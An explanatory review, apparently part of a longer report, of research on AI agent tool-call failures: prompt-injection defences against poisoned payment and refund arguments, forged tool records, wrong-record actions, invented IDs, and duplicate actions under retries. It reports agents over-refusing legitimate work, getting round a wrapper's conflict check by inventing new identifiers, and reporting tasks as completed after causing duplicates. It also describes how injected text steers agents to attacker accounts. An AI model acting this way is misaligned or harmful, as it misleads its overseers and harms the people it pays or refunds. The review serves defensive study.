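Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, counted how often checks of this kind stop a poisoned call. They tested two defences, DRIFT and Progent, with GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agents. Progent enforces rules that a model writes for each tool. In the runs they examined closely, the agents wrote 173 poisoned calls, and the defences blocked 11, all through checks on argument values. Checks on the choice of tool blocked none, as one would expect when the tool is the right one.

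CaMeL has by far the lowest attack success rate, 0.69% on Qwen, or one case in 144. It tracks the source of every value and enforces rules about where each value may go. But an agent that refused every request would also prevent every attack, so task completion matters too. With CaMeL, Qwen finished only 43.75% of its tasks when nobody was attacking, less than half of what it managed without a defence. Zhang and colleagues found an even larger drop on their own tasks. CaMeL held attack success to 1.3%, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 95.3% for undefended agents.

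### Which source may settle which fact

AuthorityFlow is an attempt to keep most of that protection at a lower cost. Like the recipe website, which could properly set the oven temperature but not choose the payment card, a source may be right for one fact and wrong for another. Wang and colleagues express this as a relation between sources and facts:

A_T(r, f) = 1 if source r may support fact f under task T, and 0 otherwise

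The first stage fills in this relation. AuthorityFlow divides each tool result into spans, pieces of text that have the same origin and that the same people can edit. It labels the basic trustworthiness of each span as high, low or unknown, and text claiming to be official does not raise its span's label. It then uses the user's task and the tool descriptions to work out which facts each span may support. It freezes the relation before it examines any proposed value, so the value cannot influence these permissions.

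In the second stage, AuthorityFlow traces each argument back to the facts it depends on, including intermediate ones. The account number in the transfer depends on who the payee is and which account belongs to them. For each fact, AuthorityFlow collects the evidence and notes which spans it came from.

The third stage applies two tests to each fact f and its evidence E:

V(f) = S(E, f) ∧ Auth(E, f)

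S is 1 if the evidence establishes the fact, regardless of who wrote the evidence. Auth is 1 if the frozen relation allows every span in the evidence to support that fact. An argument passes only if V is 1 for every fact it depends on, and the host runs the call only if every critical argument passes. The two arguments in the Hartley transfer get different results.

| Proposed value | Evidence | Does the evidence establish it? | May this source settle it? | Decision |
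|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of £640 | Amount due on Hartley's invoice | Yes | Yes, because the task is to pay this invoice | Accept |
| Account ending in 9034 | Description of a stranger's payment | Yes, it gives this number as Hartley's | No | Refuse |

The transfer does not run because one argument fails. If the model had proposed the account ending in 2210, the payee record would have satisfied both tests.

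Wang and colleagues removed parts of AuthorityFlow one at a time. With Qwen as the agent, attack success rose from 9.03% to 62.50% without the test of the source, and to 28.47% without the test of whether the evidence establishes the fact. The task-specific permissions mainly help the agent complete ordinary tasks. When AuthorityFlow gave each source a fixed level of trust whatever the task, attack success stayed about the same, at 7.64%, but the share of clean tasks completed fell from 82.64% to 59.72%. When it skipped the intermediate facts, clean-task completion fell to 56.94% and attack success rose to 11.81%.

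### What the protection costs

AuthorityFlow let through 13 of the 144 attacks on Qwen and 8 of those on GPT-4o. With the defense in place, Qwen completed 11 fewer clean tasks and GPT-4o completed 12 fewer. That is a much better tradeoff than CaMeL's, although CaMeL remains the safer choice where a single wrong payment would be very expensive.

Blocking a bad transfer still leaves Hartley unpaid. Under attack, AuthorityFlow on its own completed 27.08% of tasks with Qwen, slightly fewer than CaMeL. Wang and colleagues therefore added a step they call purification, which proposes a corrected value and sends it through the same verification. This raised the completion rate to 58.33% with Qwen and 60.42% with GPT-4o without letting any more attacks through. A person would still have to deal with the roughly four in ten attacked tasks that went unfinished.

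Some of those tasks may have been impossible. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that some attacks in the original AgentDojo overwrite information the agent needs, such as the contents of a bill the user wants to pay. If FactAuthBench contains similar cases, no defence would let the agent complete them.

### A language model decides who has authority

ScopeGate compares a value with a list, but AuthorityFlow relies on an auxiliary language model for its judgements, and the choice of that model matters a lot. Wang and colleagues tried three auxiliary models with Qwen3.6-27B as the agent.

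| Auxiliary model | Clean tasks completed | Attacked tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 82.64% | 27.08% | 9.03% |
| GPT-4o | 75.69% | 22.92% | 15.28% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.50% | 10.42% | 24.31% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the decline comes from a mismatch between the agent and the auxiliary model. Their main comparison gives some reason to doubt this. A GPT-4o agent with Qwen as its default auxiliary model was also mismatched, yet the defense cut attack success to about a tenth of the undefended rate, the same proportion as when Qwen checked itself. A simpler explanation is that some models are worse than others at judging authority.

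A bigger uncertainty is how well the auxiliary model would resist someone trying to fool it. Wang and colleagues report no attack aimed at the verifier and list its robustness to adversarial reasoning as future work. Freezing the relation prevents later changes to it, but AuthorityFlow builds the relation from spans that include the attacker's text. An attacker who knew this might write a transaction note designed to pass for a payee record from the start.

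Models also seem to judge authority poorly even when the host gives them the relevant facts. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 135 pairs of requests. In each pair, the model should carry out one request and refuse the other, and the two differ only in something the host knows, such as whether it has verified who wrote a memo. With every source labelled and the user's permissions listed, the models handled both requests correctly in 49% of pairs. They failed 37% of the legitimate requests, and when they gave a reason, it was most often that the material was sensitive. These models were acting as the agent, and a separate verifier answering a narrower question might do better.

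Like ScopeGate, AuthorityFlow would approve a forged account that had already entered its trusted records. AuthGraph, an earlier design from *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), has the same limit. It rejects a flight code that came from a hotel listing, because only the flight search may supply one, but it does not cover attacks that corrupt the flight search itself.

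### Newer models

The FactAuthBench comparison covers only Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-4o, and rates for the newest models may differ considerably. Some newer models do very well on general injection tests. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. But progress is uneven. *INFUSE* (2026) measured attack success of 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

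A low rate on general tests is also weak evidence about parameter poisoning. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of injection in AgentDojo. The first was a request for something unrelated to the user's task, such as a password change, and the second was a request for a slightly wrong version of the task, such as scheduling a payment for the wrong day. Each attack had three attempts.

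| Model | Unrelated action | Altered version of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% |

Every model was several times more likely to accept the altered task, including Meta-SecAlign, whose developers trained it specifically to resist injection. The table doesn't reliably show which model is safest, because GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek ran with reasoning off, while several others ran with it set to low. Many of the altered tasks changed the date or amount but kept the right recipient, so these rates, like FactAuthBench's, don't measure how often payments were misdirected.

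Zhang and colleagues found attack success rates of 11.1% to 23.2% across five models without defences, far below those on FactAuthBench. Attacks are probably easier to resist in their 90 cases because the user's request states which source should settle the disputed point. In one case, the user tells the agent to base a refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, while the buyer's evidence gives the amount as $1,074.99.

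They also varied how the attacker argued for the same result. Text that only stated the attacker's goal, such as a larger refund, worked in 15.0% of runs. Text that invented a rule, such as a policy of adding repair costs, worked in 21.2%, and text that misstated a fact worked in 18.6%. DRIFT's filter, which removes suspicious passages before the agent reads them, lowered the success rate to 2.4% for plain requests but only to 12.1% for false statements of fact.

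False facts are more dangerous still when they appear to come from the system. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) imitated the layout of a tool's output in text placed in an email body or similar field. The model then mistook part of this text for a separate, genuine record, with a sender or ID that the attacker had made up. On AgentDojo, ordinary injected instructions succeeded against GPT-5.2 0.2% of the time, while these forged records succeeded 49.1% of the time. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter trained to recognise injections, detected none of the 108 forgeries. The strictest version of CaMeL blocked them all, but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent.

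Forged records could also cause errors in AuthorityFlow, whose first stage has to identify where each field begins and ends. If a language model does this by reading the tool's output as text, it might make the same mistake as the agent and label a forged payee record as highly trustworthy. Ordinary code that receives each field separately from the tool would avoid this mistake, because it would receive the forged record as part of an email's body.

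## How do agents reach the wrong record when nobody attacks them?

An agent can refund the wrong order without reading any forged text. Suppose a clerk tells the shop's agent to refund Sophia Silva's kettle. If two customers have that name, the agent may pick the wrong one. It may also find the right order, 4417, but write 4471 in the tool call, or skip the search and make up a plausible number. The clerk has permission to refund any real order the agent might enter. Which remedies work depends on the kind of error, because a wrong match is always a real order, while a miscopied or invented number may not belong to any order.

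### Right tool, wrong record

Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, tested five models on 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when the contact list has more than one Alex. They compared six ways of running the agent, and it never chose the wrong tool in any of them. In the four that required it to act, it chose the wrong person, file or event in 24.0% to 26.0% of runs.

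The errors occurred in a few kinds of task. Agents that acted directly always chose the wrong calendar event when the right one depended on timing, and they chose the wrong target in 20% of runs when people shared a name. They never confused versions of a document or customer accounts with similar names. About a third of the errors came from the test's design, because they were on tasks that required asking the user a question, and these agents could not ask one.

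The other two methods let the agent hold back. One of them, a confidence gate, scores each candidate record on how well it fits the request and allows the call only if

s₁ > τ and s₁ − s₂ > δ

Here s₁ and s₂ are the best and second-best scores, τ is a minimum score and δ is a minimum lead. In the experiment, the model was prompted to make this comparison, and no separate program calculated the scores. The gate reduced wrong-record actions to zero, but agents using it completed only 31.7% of tasks, compared with 74.0% for agents that acted directly. The gate stopped agents from acting in 68.3% of runs, although only about 8% of the tasks needed a question.

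### What the search shows

An agent can hold back at the right moments only if it can find out that a second record exists. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* by keeping the request the same and changing the search results. They wrote 16 task templates in 14 domains. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and the store holds either one matching reservation or two. The agent can search, open a record by its ID and carry out one irreversible action. Its system prompt describes only its role.

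The experiments covered 36 earlier agents, plus three of the newest models in selected conditions. Each agent had 80 runs per condition. The table shows how often the agent went ahead with the action, which means guessing when two records fit equally well.

| Matching records | What the search returns | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | That record | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
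| Two | The first record only | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| Two | The first record, and a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| Two | The first record only, with this limit stated in the tool's description | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| Two | The first record and a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The count is enough to tell an agent that it should stop, and most of the earlier agents could report it correctly when asked for it separately. They still acted in more than half of the runs. Their behavior seems to depend on whether they opened the second record. They acted in 8.4% of the runs where they opened it and 73.9% of the runs where they did not.

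That comparison could mislead, since a cautious agent might both look more and act less. Results from a single model make the link more convincing. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high, it went from opening the second record in 8% of runs to 95%, and from acting in 95% of runs to 3%. When there was only one record, it still acted almost every time.

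When the search counted a second record, the newest models opened it every time and then never acted. But they went ahead about as often with no sign of a second record as they did when only one existed. The note made them cautious, but with it they acted in only 4% to 13% of runs even when there was just one match.

Users can make errors less or more likely by adding a false claim. In a second set of tasks, the user asks the agent to delete a folder and says that it is empty, but the search result shows that it contains one item. Among the 27 earlier agents that reliably acted when such a claim was true, 67% of runs ended in the action when the user said nothing about the contents, and 28% when the user made the false claim. The claim apparently gave the agents something to check. But when the user said that there was only one reservation for Sophia Silva and the search counted two, the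 share of runs that ended in the action rose from 65% to 78% among the 18 agents that reliably acted on a single match.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents check claims about the record they are about to change but accept claims about other records without checking. The two sets of tasks differed in other ways, so this is only one possible explanation. Still, a clerk who adds "she only has the one order" to be helpful may remove the agent's last reason to check for others.

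### Why no agent can do better behind a first-match search

Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent's lookups cannot distinguish one matching record from two, the agent will act equally often in both situations until it asks a question. The similar rates in the first two rows of the table are therefore not just a weakness of these models.

Imagine two stores that differ only in whether a second Sophia Silva has a reservation, and suppose that everything the agent may read looks the same in both. The agent starts with the same request, so it has the same chance of making any given first move. If that move is a search, the results look the same, so it has the same chance of making any given second move. This continues until the agent either acts or asks. Writing α₁ and α₂ for the probability that it acts first in each store, and π for whatever rule it follows,

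α₁(π) = α₂(π) for every π

If the stores look slightly different, for instance because the IDs follow a pattern, the two probabilities can differ. The gap is at most the largest difference between the two stores in the probability of any set of agent transcripts.

The same argument applies to added safeguards. A sentence in the system prompt, or a program that reviews the transcript before each call, relies on the same information as the agent, so it must reduce how often the agent acts by the same amount in both stores. An agent that always asks when there are two reservations will also ask every customer who has only one.

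In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a line in the system prompt told the agent to ask whenever a description fit more than one record. When the search gave a count, the line reduced how often the earlier agents acted from 54% to 9%. When the search returned only the first match, agents given the line acted about as often whether one record matched or two, with no agent's rate differing by more than 9 percentage points. For 23 of the 36 agents, the line also reduced how often they acted on a single record by more than 20 points. The solution is to change what the search returns or to ask the user.

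### Two customers with the same name and zip code

Zhao and colleagues used tau-bench, a popular benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, to test how much harm a first-match search can do. Its retail shop has a tool that finds a customer by name and zip code and returns the first match. No two of the shop's 500 customers share both, so the tool never returns the wrong person. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks and ran 13 earlier agents on them, for 1,131 conversations in each condition.

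When the second customer's row came first in the database, the agents changed that customer's records or used their payment method in 23.2% of conversations. Agents also revealed the second customer's private details in 92.7% of conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did little better, making these wrong-account writes in 18 of their 80 conversations (22.5%). The earlier agents made no wrong-account writes when the second customer's row came later, so whose account was at risk depended on row order.

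Zhao and colleagues then tried other lookups, with a simulated user who could give a street address if the agent asked for one. The figures for the second and third lookups below are averages over both database orders.

| Lookup | Wrote to the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's details | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match only, other customer first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
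| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with part of the address hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.5% |

With only one customer of that name, the same agents completed 66.0% of tasks.

Returning every match prevents most writes to the wrong record, but the agent often opens both profiles to tell them apart and then repeats something from the wrong one. Hiding the house number mostly stops this, but the agent then tends to ask "Do you live on Park Avenue or Elm Street?" In 63.7% of the measurable conversations, it told the user the other customer's street name.

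The street check moves the comparison to the server. The agent sends a name and zip code, and if two customers match, the server returns an error requesting a street address without identifying either customer. The agent asks the user for the street, sends the answer, and receives an account only if the street matches exactly one customer. The two zeros follow from this design, since the server never returns the other customer's account to an honest user. The completion rate is more informative, because it shows that the extra question barely reduced the share of tasks completed.

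However, anyone who knows Sophia Silva's street could reach her account this way, so the shop would still need a login. Zhao and colleagues did not test users who lie about their street or don't know it. They also didn't try the simpler alternative of returning every match and telling the agent to ask for the street.

It also matters whether the answer to the agent's question identifies the right account. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made 14 wrong-account writes after raising a doubt about the account. Ten followed a reply that did not distinguish between the two customers, and the other four came after the user told the agent to continue with an account that the agent had described as verified.

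The figure of about a quarter applies only when two customers share a name and zip code and the wrong one comes first. Few real tools seem to behave like the one in tau-bench. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools and found 85 in MCP servers and agent toolkits that limit the number of results without indicating that more exist. But 79 of these return at least ten records, enough to show both Sophia Silvas. Only four tools clearly returned just the first of several matches, and three of those were in benchmarks. The researchers picked the tools by hand, so their survey can't show how common the problem is in use.

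### Miscopied identifiers

An agent that has found the right record still has to write the record's ID correctly. A post on tianpan.co describes a refund that went to account `acct_7H9j2` instead of `acct_7H9j3`, with every step in the log marked as successful. The post has no measurements of its own, and there seems to be no published study of how often agents miscopy record IDs in tool calls. The most closely related experiments reach different conclusions.

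The most reassuring study is *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which asked recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random strings almost perfectly. They failed on long runs of the same letter, where they lost their place and wrote too many or too few letters. Most IDs look much more like the random strings.

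But each prompt in that test contained only one string to copy, so Guo and colleagues did not test lookalike IDs, which are common in a shop that numbers its orders in sequence. Models appear to copy by matching what they have just written to an earlier passage and taking whatever comes next. If `acct_7H9j2` and `acct_7H9j3` are both in the context, they are identical until the last character, and the model needs some other clue to choose the right one.

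A small test with many IDs gave worse results. In *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad*, Hale had Claude Haiku group 200 items under 100 class IDs. The model made 29 and 68 errors in two runs with UUIDs, a standard 36-character format, and 7 and 5 errors in two runs with small whole numbers. These totals include dropped IDs and wrong item counts as well as misspellings, so they are not a copying error rate. On a task half the size, the format made no difference. Hale, who works for a company that sells tools to AI developers, recommends giving the model short handles instead of the real IDs.

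Long lists are even harder to copy. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), models had to copy lists of numbers exactly into a program. On average they reproduced 63% of the numbers in lists of 100, 16% in lists of 300 and 7% in lists of 500, although some models copied the shortest lists perfectly.

These results suggest that a current model will rarely miscopy a single order number that doesn't resemble anything else in its context. The risk is probably higher when an agent updates hundreds of records at once or works from a table of nearly identical numbers, but nobody has measured it for real tool calls.

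### Invented identifiers

The only direct measurement of invented IDs comes from *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026), which connected Qwen3-32B to simulated factory data and asked it 72 ordinary questions, such as which faults were most common at the bonding station. The tools needed the station's code, S4. When the tool accepted any text, the model made up an ID in 31 of the 72 cases (43%), typically a plausible one like BOND-1. When the schema listed the valid codes, the model invented none.

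Most of the invented codes produced no error message. The database found no records for BOND-1, and the agent took this to mean there had been no problems. In one case during development, it praised the quality of a bonding station that had the most reported defects on the line that week. Chethan writes that 27 of the 31 invented codes led to empty results of this kind, but the paper's table lists 27 empty results separately from the 31, so the exact number is unclear.

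The 43% probably overstates the danger for an agent that searches before it acts. With free text, the tool's schema listed no valid codes, so the model was likely to guess. The study also used a single, fairly small model. Even with the fixed list, a model that confuses two stations can still choose the wrong code.

Other studies show that invention is common but do not give a usable rate. *StateMirror* (2026) identified 9,595 tool calls in which coding agents relied on something that did not exist, and more than 85% of these involved files or Python names. In *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025), wrongly extracted argument values made up 15.5% of GPT-4o's errors and invented values 8.1%, but these are shares of all its errors and cover every kind of argument.

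Agents seldom recover once a wrong value passes validation. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong value of the correct type. In runs where every call then passed validation, the share of wrong final answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports that an agent may also pick a wrong target while repairing a half-finished job, for instance by ordering the wrong product.

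### Why the format of an ID matters

Whether a miscopied or invented ID does any harm depends largely on how many of the possible IDs are in use. If the model writes a wrong ID at random,

P(the ID belongs to a real record) = IDs in use ÷ possible IDs

Suppose the shop uses six-digit order numbers, which allow 1,000,000 possibilities, and 400,000 of them are in use. A random wrong number then matches a real order about 40% of the time. The usual kind of random UUID has 122 random bits, which allow about 5.3 × 10³⁶ possibilities. With the same 400,000 orders, the chance that a random UUID matches one is about 7.5 × 10⁻³², which is effectively zero.

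If a shop numbers its orders in sequence, the mistakes a model actually makes are more dangerous than random ones. If the orders run from 000000 to 399999, any error confined to the last five digits gives another real order. If the model gets one digit wrong, and every position and every wrong digit is equally likely, the result is a real order about 89% of the time.

UUIDs may well cause more copying errors, as Hale's test suggests, but almost all of those errors will end in a "not found" message instead of a refund to the wrong person. For a tool that changes things, the extra errors are worth accepting. For a tool that only searches, the host must make sure an unknown ID produces an error, because an empty result can mislead the agent, as it did with BOND-1.

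A shop that wants to keep short numbers can add a check digit, an extra digit calculated from the others. One common method, the Luhn formula, works like this for order 4417:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit, beginning with the last. The 7 becomes 14 and the first of the two middle digits, 4, becomes 8.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9, so 14 becomes 5.
3. Add everything up: 4 + 8 + 1 + 5 = 18.
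4. Choose the check digit that brings the total to a multiple of 10. Here it is 2, and the full order number is 44172.

If the model swaps the 1 and the 7 and writes 44712, the total comes to 23 and the host rejects the number. The formula catches every single-digit error and every swap of neighbouring digits except 0 and 9. A random number passes one time in ten, so the chance that an invented number matches a real order falls from 40% to 4%.

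Check digits and UUIDs don't help when the model writes the correct ID of the wrong record. With their check digits, orders 4417 and 4471 become 44172 and 44719, and both pass the formula. If the agent picks the wrong Sophia Silva, her order number is valid too. The host can catch that mistake only by comparing the order with another fact about the request, such as the email address of the customer who asked for the refund.

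## What goes wrong when the model writes sequence numbers and retry keys?

An agent can find the right order, copy its number correctly and still refund it twice if it writes the wrong value in a bookkeeping field such as the `retry_key`. No check on who may receive a refund will catch that error.

### What each field is for

A sequence number gives a message's place in a series. A receiver that has just processed message 17 can discard a second 17 as a duplicate, and if 19 arrives next, it can detect that 18 is missing. The host should assign the numbers because it sends every message, including automatic resends that the model never sees. If the model assigned them and lost count, it might number a new refund 17, and the receiver would discard the refund as a duplicate.

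A call ID matches a tool's result to the call that requested it, which matters when an agent makes several calls at once. The agent framework should issue it. A call ID doesn't reliably show whether a refund has already happened, because one refund may take several calls. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) warns that a framework can't rely on call IDs to protect against repeats if it creates a new one whenever it re-runs a step.

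An idempotency key identifies the change someone wants to make. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) separates a logical operation, such as paying an invoice, from the attempts to carry it out. The key must stay the same for every attempt at one operation and differ for every new operation, so whoever issues it has to remember what the agent has already tried.

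| Field | What it identifies | On a retry | Who should issue it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | A message's place in a series | Stays the same if the host resends the message | The part of the host that sends messages |
| Call ID | One tool call | Changes if the model writes the call again | The agent framework |
| Idempotency key | One intended change | Must stay the same | The host, when it first records the operation |

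### A refund that times out

Suppose the customer keeps the damaged £40 kettle and the clerk agrees to refund £15. A payment service can easily refuse to refund the full price twice, but two £15 refunds total less than £40.

1. The agent requests a £15 refund on order 4417 with the key K1.
2. The payment service pays the customer and saves the result under K1.
3. The connection drops before the reply arrives, so the host sees only a timeout.

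What happens next depends on the key in the following request.

| Next request | Key | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same refund | K1 | The service returns the saved result and pays nothing more |
| The same refund | K2 | The service pays another £15 |
| A refund on order 4502, for another customer | K1 | The service returns an error, or returns the first refund's result and pays nothing |
| A second £15 refund on order 4417, for a missing lid | K1 | The service treats it as a repeat and pays nothing |
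| The same refund, after the service has deleted K1 | K1 | The service pays another £15 |

For order 4502, the result depends on whether the service compares the new request with the original. Stripe does this and returns an error if the details differ, according to its *Idempotent requests*. Until 2015, it returned an error only when someone reused a key for a different type of request, according to *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters* (2015). A service that checks only the key would return the success message for order 4417, and the agent might then tell the second customer that the money is on its way. Comparing the details doesn't help with the missing lid, because the two requests are identical.

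A user's bug report, *Stripe Idempotency Key Bug*, describes a legitimate payment that failed this way. A customer tried to pay an invoice before verifying a bank account and received an error. After the customer verified the account and retried, the billing software sent the same key, so Stripe returned the old error.

Keys also expire. Stripe may delete them after 24 hours, while Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes. As *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out, a key protects a payment only if the longest possible delay between two attempts is shorter than the key's lifetime. An agent that sets a failed refund aside overnight for a clerk to review could easily exceed Chargebee's window.

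### How often agents repeat an action

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) uses LIMBO, a simulation of six services including billing, email and software deployment, to measure how agents handle such failures. LIMBO can make a request fail in twelve ways and keeps its own record of every change that takes effect. The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models, and in each task the agent was told to perform every action exactly once.

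The table shows the share of episodes in which agents caused a duplicate. The leading models are GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The weaker models are MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini.

| What happened to the first request | What the agent saw | Leading models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply never arrived | A timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
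| It took effect, but the server reported a failure | An error | 8% | 47% |
| It took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | A timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| The service received it twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The leading models do well in the first case because they check for the payment before sending it again. If the original request is still in transit, that check finds nothing and the agent sends a second request. If the network delivers a request twice, the agent gets no error and has no reason to check, so only a key in the original request can prevent the duplicate.

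Waiting before resending a request didn't help much. When the original was still on its way, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were reading from listings that update late, and they allowed for that delay but not for the time the original might still take to arrive.

The leading models caused duplicates less often when they had no way to look up a write afterwards than when they had an unreliable way. In episodes where the original request took effect, the rates were 13% without a lookup and 28% to 31% with one. When they couldn't look up the write, the models usually asked a human operator, who in LIMBO always knew the answer.

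The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes that produced a duplicate, so a clerk would seldom learn of the duplicate from the agent. Duplicates may also be more common in ordinary use, because these agents were instructed to act exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six models, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% in cases where an immediate check would have shown whether the action had already happened.

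### Why checking can't replace a key

Li proves two propositions that explain this pattern. The first concerns a write that accepts no key and times out at time t₀. Imagine two worlds. In one, the service never carries out the request. In the other, it carries it out later, at t₀ + δ. Let λ be the delay before a completed write appears in the listings. If the agent follows a rule that always completes the task in the first world within time T, then

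for every δ > T + λ, the same rule causes a duplicate in the second world

In the first world, the agent can complete the task only by resending the request by t₀ + T. Until then, the second world looks identical, with the same timeout and empty listing. The agent therefore resends the request there too, and afterwards the original takes effect. Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of argument for the two Sophia Silvas.

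If the service guarantees that no request takes longer than some time Δ, the agent can solve this by waiting until t₀ + Δ + λ and checking once. In LIMBO, when every delayed request took 90 seconds, a host that assumed a limit of two minutes achieved exactly one effect in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a host that assumed a limit of one hour did so in only 84%, and the average episode lasted 50 simulated minutes. Agents with keys reached 92% in under a minute.

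The second proposition assumes a service that carries out at most one request per key and returns the original result for repeats. If an agent resends a request with the same key until it gets a reply, the request takes effect exactly once. It can't take effect twice because every copy has the same key, including a delayed original and a copy the network delivers twice, and it must take effect at least once because the agent stops only when the service replies. For a batch of writes, the service must also resume where it stopped. The proposition no longer holds once the service deletes the key. If it keeps keys for 30 minutes, it would treat an original request that arrives two hours late as new.

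To test the effect of keys, Li added an optional key to every write in LIMBO that could cause a duplicate and described the key in the tool's documentation. Four models used a key in 98% of the episodes with a fault, and their overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate for requests still on their way fell from 61% to 9%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on the second.

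Many real tools may not offer agents a key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents. The protocol's ordinary web interface requires a key to complete a checkout, but its MCP version makes the key optional. In the paper's formal model, repeating a checkout without a key can repeat both the payment and the order. MCP lets developers mark a tool as safe to repeat, but Trofimov and Novikov note that this is an unenforced yes-or-no hint that supplies no key.

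### New keys for old operations

A key works only if the agent reuses it, and the evidence on whether models do so is mixed. In LIMBO, when the original request had carried a key and was still in transit, agents reused that key in 432 of their repeat requests and changed it in only two. In one of those two, the agent added `-retry1` to the end of the key, which made the second request look new.

Trofimov and Novikov studied agents in AppWorld, a simulation of shopping, email and payment apps. The agents write short programs that make several calls. If a program fails on its third call, the first two have already taken effect, and the agent usually rewrites the program and runs it again. The researchers sampled 200 such failures from recorded runs. Database records showed that part of the program had taken effect in 145 of them, and the outcome was clear in 143.

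In 30 of the 143 cases, the agent's recovery did lasting harm. Twenty repeated an earlier effect, four destroyed data unrelated to the task, and six made a wrong change for the first time. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate a harm rate of 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Language models assigned most of the labels, but one researcher reviewed every harmful case.

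In a pilot with 17 of these episodes, Trofimov and Novikov then asked a small model, gpt-oss-20b, to give each operation its own identifier. A wrapper around the tools returned the saved result whenever the model reused an identifier. The wrapper made no measurable difference. Recoveries did harm in six episodes without the wrapper, five with it, and seven when the model could make changes only through it. The model kept issuing new identifiers for operations it had already carried out. In three cases the wrapper reported a conflict with completed work, and each time the model bypassed the conflict by choosing another identifier.

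The strength of the models explains part of the difference from LIMBO. Only nine of the 200 AppWorld episodes used models from 2026, and the pilot's model is far weaker than most of those in LIMBO. The task was also harder, because an agent in LIMBO repeats a single call whose key is still in its context, while an agent in AppWorld rewrites a whole program and has to match the new lines to the old ones. Seventeen episodes are also too few to show that model-written identifiers don't help, especially since the researchers chose ten of the episodes because the original recovery had gone wrong.

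Even a strong model can't copy a key that is no longer in its context. Many frameworks save an agent's state at intervals and restore the last saved state after a crash. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes an agent that invents a reference number and sends Bob $500. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, whose malformed reply crashes the agent. The framework restores the state from before the transfer. The agent writes a new reference number, and the bank pays Bob another $500 without Bob having to change the recipient or the amount. In tests with Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank, all ten runs with a restore paid twice, and none of the ten without one did.

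Text in the context can also lead a model to the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models the valid key for a request that had timed out, along with a second key that offered no protection. GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the second one a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always used the valid key. The researchers wrote the labels themselves and tested only four software tasks, but an attacker who can place text in a tool's output could write a similarly misleading label.

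### Keys made from the content of a call

A host can avoid relying on the model's memory by calculating the key from the request. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, use

k = hash(agent, action, payload, time period)

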